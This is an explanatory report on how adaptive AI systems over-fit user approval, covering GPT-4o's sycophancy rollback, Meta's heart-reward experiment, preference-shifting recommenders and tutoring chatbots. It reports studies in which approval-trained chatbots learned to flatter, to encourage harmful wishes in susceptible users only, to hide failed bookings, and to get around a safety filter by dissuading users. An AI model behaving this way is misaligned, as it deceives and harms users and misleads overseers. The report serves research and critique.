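### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

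The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. The company called this an early assessment. It didn't publish the weights or compare versions trained with and without the ratings, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed.

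Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response, and later said this was the wrong decision. The user trial was a weak check on the new reward because the trial relied partly on the same thumbs ratings as the reward.

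The company monitored usage and feedback after the launch, and by Sunday 27 April it had realised that something was wrong. That night, engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials looked good. It also planned to try some updates on volunteers first and to announce even small updates. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to offer users a choice of personalities.

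Letting users choose between chatbots may not reduce sycophancy, though. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots: one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one.

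### Training on hearts at Meta

Meta's experiment provides the numbers missing from OpenAI's accounts. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted heart reactions (0, 0.1 or 0.3). All three weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and 28% with the larger one. Because hearts are rare, the 28% increase amounts to about 28 more per 100,000 messages. The helpfulness score fell by 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger one.

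The chatbot became more cheerful and said goodbye more often. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get one. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the version with the largest weight, which sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still typing. The model that predicted hearts was poor at telling true statements from false ones, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals.

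Repeated farewells are easy to spot. A chatbot that flattered only the people who responded well to flattery would be much harder to catch.

### Learning whom to mislead

Williams and colleagues tested whether training on users' approval could produce such a chatbot. They used simulated users: a second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs up and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as thumbs down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these labels, collected new conversations and repeated the process. There were four settings:

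| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling | To encourage it |
| Booking a ticket or table | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice about a risky action | The user taking the action and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
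| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The chatbot started from a safety-trained version of Llama 3 that behaved well in most of these conversations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times as large as the Llama model.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some users susceptible. These users, whom background notes described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. The others were independent and rewarded honest advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while advising everyone else properly.

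A hypothetical example shows why so few susceptible users are enough. They rate encouragement 9 and honesty 4, while the other users rate encouragement 2 and honesty 8.

| Policy | Average rating with 2% susceptible |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 2.14 |
| Be honest with everyone | 7.92 |
| Encourage only the susceptible | 8.02 |

A chatbot that treats users differently gains slightly more approval from the 2% without losing any from the rest. This is ordinary personalisation, learned from ratings that don't reflect people's interests. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would expect to find only two harmful ones, and would have a 13% chance of finding none.

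Removing the word "gullible" from the notes didn't help. In one version, half the users were susceptible, and the only clue was a favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned the difference even faster. In another version, both kinds of user started with identical messages, so the chatbot could only tell them apart as they talked. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

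### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only a little. The chatbot scored better on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the safeguard made it look safer even though it was still harmful.

The researchers also had another AI model read the training conversations and remove harmful ones. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, they told the filter that hiding errors from the user was deception. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings. Instead, it learned to talk people out of making them, for instance by raising doubts about the trip, and the filter often missed this.

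These results show what can happen but not how often it does. The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward bad advice, and they made the booking tool fail every time. They acknowledge that it is unrealistic for risky actions to lead reliably to a good experience. Real people might complain, leave or notice the next day that they had no ticket. Their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might also not match the extremes of a 10-point scale. The 2% finding makes the experiment more relevant to real products, because only a small minority of users would need to behave like the simulated ones.

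### Profiles and memory

A chatbot can also adapt to a person without further training. Many store notes about their users and add them to later prompts. OpenAI said in 2025 that this memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 language models messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement, with or without a one-paragraph profile of the user. Placing a matching profile just before the message raised unwarranted agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference. The effect shrank when a long conversation about science and mathematics came between the profile and the message. The users were invented and companies have since released newer models, so these figures don't show how often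 today's chatbots mislead real people.

The form in which a chatbot's memory is stored also affects sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared short notes extracted from earlier chats with the chats themselves. On average, sycophancy was 2.38 times as frequent with the notes as with the chats on science questions, and 1.55 times as frequent on moral ones. Replacing the notes with summaries of the chats reduced it. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that memory profiles increased agreement in several models but not in Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because that model is poor at building profiles.

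Dropping users' ratings from training wouldn't remove sycophancy altogether. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on an AI judge's verdicts instead of user ratings. The model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the judge's instructions stressed values such as supportiveness, and 36.9% when they stressed the opposite. The researchers had picked values likely to show this effect, but values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

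### Effects on real users

People rate sycophantic advice highly even when it makes them less willing to resolve a conflict. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

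The team then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated the replies' quality 9% higher and were more willing to use the chatbot again. The study measured intentions after one conversation, so it can't show whether fewer people actually apologised.

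Ibrahim and colleagues ran a longer experiment, following 1,364 adults for three weeks. By the end, those given a sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 on a seven-point scale) than those given a neutral one (5.70), though they spent no less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated.

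*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that many people who discussed ChatGPT online found its flattery irritating, and that a few described something like an addiction to being validated. But users have to notice sycophancy to rate it poorly. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices who solved problems with a highly sycophantic chatbot were largely unaware of how it affected the answers.

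### What users know that raters don't

Users' ratings still contain information that paid raters can't supply. Han and colleagues argue that raters apply the researchers' guidelines, while users know what they wanted. Their heart predictor's scores for ten new versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. New users who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to be active a week later, though people may also return to a chatbot because it flatters them. These results show that hearts reflect something about what users like, but the study didn't test whether paid raters would have predicted users' preferences less well.

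Written corrections are more informative than heart reactions. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) used real conversations in which users had objected to a reply. Two AI models revised the reply with or without seeing the objection. The larger model fixed the problem 89% of the time with the objection and 70% without it. The smaller model fixed it 53% of the time with the objection and 26% without it.

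An AI judge compared revisions made with and without the user's feedback. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge chose it in just 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller, so a developer relying on the judge might conclude that the feedback was useless. However, a second AI judge had decided which problems counted as fixed, and on real conversations it agreed only weakly with a human check. The evidence is firmer for replies that the researchers had damaged on purpose, because they knew the right answer. Feedback raised the larger model's success rate on these replies from 86% to 96% and the smaller model's from 43% to 78%, although a program had written the feedback.

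The study compared users with AI judges, not with paid raters. It also found that only about 48% of the users' objections applied to everyone who might ask the same question. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has given useful information about themselves, but a developer shouldn't train the chatbot to make every recipe vegan.

Earlier work had found such feedback less useful for training. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports that learning from the content of users' complaints helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Praise was a particular problem because some users praised a model for complying with requests it should have refused.

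Developers could use approval without letting it outweigh quality. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply also scores highly for helpfulness, though they haven't tested this. In the business-plan example, a minimum quality score of 0.7 would rule out the flattering reply however much people liked it, and approval could still count when choosing between two honest replies that differed in tone. The method depends on flattery not raising the quality score, but that score usually comes from the choices of paid raters, who also lean towards agreeable replies.

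## Over-adaptation across the cases

Over-adaptation includes several faults with different causes. A minimum quality score might stop a chatbot from flattering its users, but it wouldn't correct a chatbot that has drawn the wrong conclusion from three ratings or one that still acts on preferences its user no longer has. Fixing one fault can also make another worse. The table divides over-adaptation into four kinds and gives a test for each.

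| Kind of over-adaptation | Case | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting chance patterns in one person's data | Tega's separate table for each child, with about 3.5 examples per entry | Compare the personal policy with a shared one on new data from that person |
| Fitting a person who has since changed | HeartSteps, which kept sending suggestions after their effect had begun to fall | Check whether recent records alone predict the person better than all the records do |
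| Fitting the proxy reward instead of the person's interest | Meta's chatbot, which earned more hearts as its helpfulness score fell | Check whether an outcome outside the reward improves as the reward rises |
| Changing the person to suit the system | X2T's typists, who may have changed how they looked at the buttons | Switch the system off and compare its users with people randomly assigned to go without it |

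### Partial pooling

Suppose the designer of the spelling app wants to predict how many new spellings a learner will pick up in a session of hard words. In this invented example, learners average 5, but one learner averages only 1 in the first three sessions, perhaps because of a cold. Predicting 1 would give too much weight to three sessions, and predicting 5 would ignore the learner's own results.

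*Partial pooling* mixes the two averages. The weight on the person's own data is

w = n / (n + noise variance / variance between people)

and everyone's average gets the rest. Here n is the number of sessions. The noise variance measures how much one learner's results vary from session to session, and the variance between people measures how much learners' true averages differ. If these are 9 and 1, the weight is 3 / (3 + 9), or 0.25, after three sessions, and the estimate is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 5 = 4. After 27 sessions the weight is 0.75. If the learner's average has recovered to 3 by then, the estimate is 3.5.

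The next table gives the average squared error of each method with these variances.

| Sessions | Own average only | Everyone's average only | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 27 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

After three sessions, an app that relies only on the learner's own data does much worse than one that treats all learners alike. It takes nine sessions to do as well.

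The right amount of pooling depends on how much people differ. If the variance between people were also 9, the weight would reach 0.75 after only three sessions. Handwriting probably varies widely between people, since the interfaces that Gao and colleagues trained on one writer hardly worked for anyone else. Step counts are much noisier, so it makes sense that HeartSteps starts everyone from the estimates of an earlier trial.

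Pooling works well on average but can give poor estimates for unusual people. A learner whose true average is 1 would still get an estimate of about 2 after 27 sessions. A designer could pool each learner only with similar ones, but would then have fewer people to learn from.

The personal policy will nearly always look better on the records used to fit it, so the designer has to check for chance patterns using data that played no part in the fitting. Ghosh and colleagues studied a related question, how often chance alone produces a striking pattern, by rerunning HeartSteps with the effect of prompts removed.

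### Short and long memories

Partial pooling gives last year's sessions as much influence as yesterday's, so 27 sessions get a weight of 0.75 even if they all took place before an injury or a summer of practice.

One remedy is to average only the most recent sessions. Averaging too few makes the prediction noisy, and averaging too many makes it out of date. Suppose the noise variance is still 9 and a learner improves by 0.1 spellings per session. If the app averages the last m sessions to predict the next one, noise adds 9/m to the squared error. The average also lags behind the learner by 0.1 × (m + 1)/2 spellings, which adds the square of that amount.

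| Sessions remembered | Error from noise | Error from staleness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.04 | 3.04 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 1.17 |
| 30 | 0.30 | 2.40 | 2.70 |

The best memory length here is twelve sessions. If the learner improved five times as fast, the best length would be four sessions, and the total error would still be about 3.8. No memory length works well for a learner who changes quickly and whose data are noisy.

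Sudden changes need a different method. The app could compare the average of the last four sessions with the average of the 30 before them and raise an alarm when they differ by more than chance would explain. With these variances, the threshold for a single check would be about 3.2 spellings, so the check would miss a real drop of 3 more than half the time.

### Outcomes outside the reward

More data reduces errors from chance, and more recent data reduces errors from staleness. Neither helps when the reward is wrong, because the system only gets better at earning that reward. Tega could have perfect data on a child and still choose exciting books over instructive ones, because its reward included facial arousal.

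Checking for over-adaptation requires measuring an outcome that the reward leaves out. Comparing several strengths of the reward, as Meta did with hearts, also helps, because a proxy can track the real outcome up to a point and then diverge from it.

General satisfaction scores can miss a system's influence even when they aren't part of the reward. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that an AI adviser influenced people's decisions more when it used personal context. People also reported feeling more influenced, but the researchers detected no change in how participants evaluated the adviser. Designers should therefore ask people directly whether the system influenced them, as well as whether they liked it.

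### Recommenders that change their users

A recommender system, which chooses the posts, videos or articles in a feed, can raise its score by changing its users. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a news recommender that earns points for predicting clicks. It can learn what its readers like, narrow their interests until their clicks are easy to predict, or drive away readers whose clicks it predicts badly.

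Krueger and colleagues use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for any change an algorithm causes in its own data. Such changes can be good, as when a collision warning makes a driver brake and so prevents the predicted crash.

Making the system shortsighted seems like a safeguard, since an algorithm with a discount factor of 0 counts only the current reward and gains nothing from influencing its users now to earn more later. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which an agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round. A shortsighted agent should never cooperate.

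A basic RL algorithm behaved as expected. The researchers then trained many agents side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. These agents often learned to cooperate, because the selection favoured agents that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation. Q-learning, the algorithm used in Tega and Kiwi, also went wrong, even without selection. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because it tended to repeat its last action, it usually cooperated just after having cooperated, and it credited the new cooperation with the benefit of the earlier one.

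Selection had a similar effect on a simulated news site built on the assumption that showing an article increases interest in its topic. The recommender's predictions became more accurate, and its readers' interests changed faster and further. Moving the agents between copies of the environment, so that each agent's preparations benefited another, largely solved the problem in the game but did not work on the news site. A company that keeps whichever version of its feed scores best in user trials is also selecting, so it could end up with a feed that changes people even if no version plans ahead.

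Designers could try to predict such changes before releasing a recommender. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model on past choices to forecast how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender. They compared the forecast with what would happen under a recommender that picks items at random, their stand-in for having no recommender.

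In one simulation, an RL recommender pushed users towards a single set of preferences. A shortsighted recommender did the same to a lesser degree, and one penalized for causing unusual changes scored best on the researchers' measure. All the users were simulated, so the experiment shows that the method can recover the kinds of changes the researchers built in, but not how much real recommenders change people.

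Some evidence comes from real users. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction, but had no detectable effect on which party they identified with. These users also began following conservative activists and kept following them after the algorithm was off.

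Switching the other way, from the algorithm to a chronological feed, had little effect on people's views (Nature Asia, 2026). If a system has already changed its users, it can look harmless in a test that switches it off. Earlier experiments, including one with Meta, had found little effect from switching off, and Nature Asia points out that they couldn't rule out that the algorithm had already changed people. In the X experiment, the political effect may have been a by-product of showing people posts that held their attention. The experiment doesn't show that the algorithm changed people because the change increased engagement.

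### Which self to serve

If a system can change what a person wants, its designer has to decide which version of that person it should serve. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, the state includes the person's current preferences and beliefs, and each version of the person may score the same action differently.

In one of its examples, Bob doesn't want his feed to show him conspiracy theories, but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. The first exposure scores -100 by his original standards. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later exposure scores +100. Over three steps the total is +100, so a system that adds up Bob's approval at each step will convert him.

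In another example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet even though it wouldn't make him happy, and he dislikes it once he becomes one. The table gives the paper's eight answers to whose preferences should count.

| Whose preferences count | Why this can fail |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by turning Bob into someone easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the person finally approves of it |
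| The person's at the start | The system entrenches old views, or keeps Derek writing poems he hates |
| Those the person would have developed without the system | The system can't help people improve on that path, and may still push Derek into poetry |
| The person's at each moment, with a ban on changing them | There may be almost nothing the system is allowed to do |
| The person's at the next step only | The system still chooses clickbait, and it can't plan |
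| Those of a version of the person chosen as the right one | Someone has to choose, and serving that version can still change the person into another |
| Those of every possible version, so that the system acts only if all prefer this to doing nothing | The versions often disagree, so the system does nothing |

Recommenders trained by RL roughly follow the first answer. Ordinary chatbot training is closer to the second, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

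Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. A system that plans one step ahead shows clickbait because it gets clicks. One that plans further ahead can learn that clickbait makes users lose trust, which is one reason YouTube explored longer planning. But longer planning also creates the incentive to convert Bob, which appears only when his feed plans at least three steps ahead.

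One objection is that all teaching changes people. A child who hates reading may object to a reading tutor and later be glad of it, and this child's case is mathematically the same as Bob's. The paper acknowledges that changing the story but none of the numbers can make the same influence seem welcome. A rule that uses only preferences and rewards therefore can't distinguish the tutor from the conspiracy feed.

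Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, extend the objection by arguing that influence is unavoidable and often desirable, as when schools teach tolerance or health campaigns discourage smoking. They criticise the cautious last answer in the table because a system can always satisfy it by doing nothing. They would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within limits. For example, it should not set people's short-term wants against their deeper values, and people should endorse the result when they look back.

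Judging the change in hindsight doesn't help with Bob, because he would endorse his conversion. Kanwal and Tran also call for limits on manipulation and for keeping beliefs grounded in evidence, which would rule out his feed. But someone must measure the influence and decide how much to tolerate, and their paper sketches how this might work.

The objection defeats any rule that treats all change in people as harm. It also counts against using a random recommender as the standard, since a good teacher would depart from it too. But it doesn't justify changing people just because the change raises a system's score. A reading tutor has a publicly stated aim, and anyone can check whether it worked by giving the child an unfamiliar book.

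### Students who lost access to a chatbot

Lost skill is easier to measure than changed preferences, because researchers can take the system away and test people without it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. Some of the same researchers later ran the Taipei programming trial.

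An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students practised and took an exam without notes or laptops. Each exam question closely resembled a practice problem. Each class was in one of three groups, which differed only in the help students had during practice: books and notes, an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, or a version that had the solutions and gave hints instead of answers. In the table, the score for each chatbot group is the average score of the students without a chatbot plus the estimated effect of that chatbot.

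| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28 | 32 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 65 | 32 |

Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice and 17% worse in the exam than students without one. A tutor rewarded for practice scores would have learned to give the same kind of help. A version that gave hints removed almost all the harm, but it didn't raise exam scores, despite a large gain in practice.

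The ordinary chatbot's mistakes on a practice problem had no clear effect on how much worse its users did on the matching exam question, even though it gave the right answer to only about half of the practice problems and might have misled students. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mainly used it as a crutch. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?" They didn't think they had learned less than the others.

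The exam came straight after practice, so the result shows that students learned less during the session, not that they lost skills they already had. Neither chatbot adapted its policy to its students, so the result is evidence about relying on help, which adaptive systems can encourage or discourage.

Help can also affect whether people keep trying. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online participants fraction problems. Some participants had an AI assistant, which the researchers later removed without warning. In the first experiment, people who had used the assistant solved 57% of the final three problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 73% and skipped 11%. But the researchers had excluded people who did badly in the practice stage, where the AI could hide a lack of skill, so the groups may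 have differed in ability.

A second experiment fixed this with a test at the start, and the gap shrank. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. People who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who said they had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, though, so less motivated people may have been more likely to ask for answers.

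Other experiments found benefits. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it. Those who could use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test taken without it, and about three-quarters of the gain remained a week later. They spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. In the Turkish classrooms, by contrast, asking for the answer replaced practice of the skill that the exam tested. This difference in tasks may explain much of the difference in results.

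### Keeping the person at work

Rehabilitation robots can create the same problem with muscles. Reducing the triceps' work helps a PulseRide user with a sore shoulder, but it could defeat the purpose of the exercise for a patient relearning a movement.

Suppose an arm movement takes 10 units of force. On a bad day the patient manages 4, and the robot learns to supply the other 6. The next day the patient could manage 8, but 4 is still enough. The arm follows the right path, so the robot detects no error and keeps supplying 6. Rehabilitation researchers call this drop in effort *slacking*.

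*Assist-as-needed* control is meant to prevent this slacking. As Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Shaping high-performance wearable robots for human motor and sensory reconstruction and enhancement*, the robot applies torque only when the limb strays far from the intended movement, so the patient has to correct small errors unaided. A patient could still let the arm lag until the robot helps, so the method reduces the incentive to slack without removing it.

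A designer can also reduce the help gradually. If the robot cuts its force by 10% after every successful repetition, a force of 6 units falls to about 2.1 after ten successes, as long as the patient makes up the difference. The help has to rise again after failures, or a tired patient will be stuck. Fading makes sense when the goal is independence, but not in a typing interface for someone with a progressive disease, who needs more help each year.

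Another approach, making students wait for help, did badly in one trial. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study an economics text, then tested them all unaided. Students who had an AI tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those who had none. Students who got the tutor only after reading alone for ten minutes scored 0.13 higher, which was not significant. The difference between the two AI groups was uncertain (p = 0.066), but it doesn't support the claim that an enforced delay helps. The trial did not test withdrawing help gradually.

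Regularly testing people without the system would reveal any loss of skill that doesn't show in their practice scores. These tests need a comparison group, since losing a familiar tool may itself be disruptive. In their second experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions and took that away too. Testing people without the system makes sense for a mathematics tutor, but not for a prosthetic knee.

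Continued randomisation helps detect changes in how a person responds, but its precision depends on how often the system tries something other than the option it currently rates highest. In the earlier example of exercise prompts, prompting half the time gave a standard error of 38 steps. If the app departed from that option only 5% of the time, the standard error would be about 87 steps. Randomising single prompts also can't reveal a gradual change caused by the app as a whole, since that change affects the person on days with and without prompts. To detect it, researchers have to assign some people to a version that doesn't adapt, or to no app.

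User control appeals to people who dislike being steered. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence its users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. A reset button would help a typist whose handwriting had changed, because the typist knows which letters they meant to write. But it would have done little for the Turkish students, who didn't realise that the chatbot had held them back.

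People could instead set limits before a system has had a chance to influence them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order her some. The assistant could make her wait a day, which would separate a craving from a considered change of mind. If she asks again the next day, the designer still has to decide whether the assistant should follow her original instruction or her new request.
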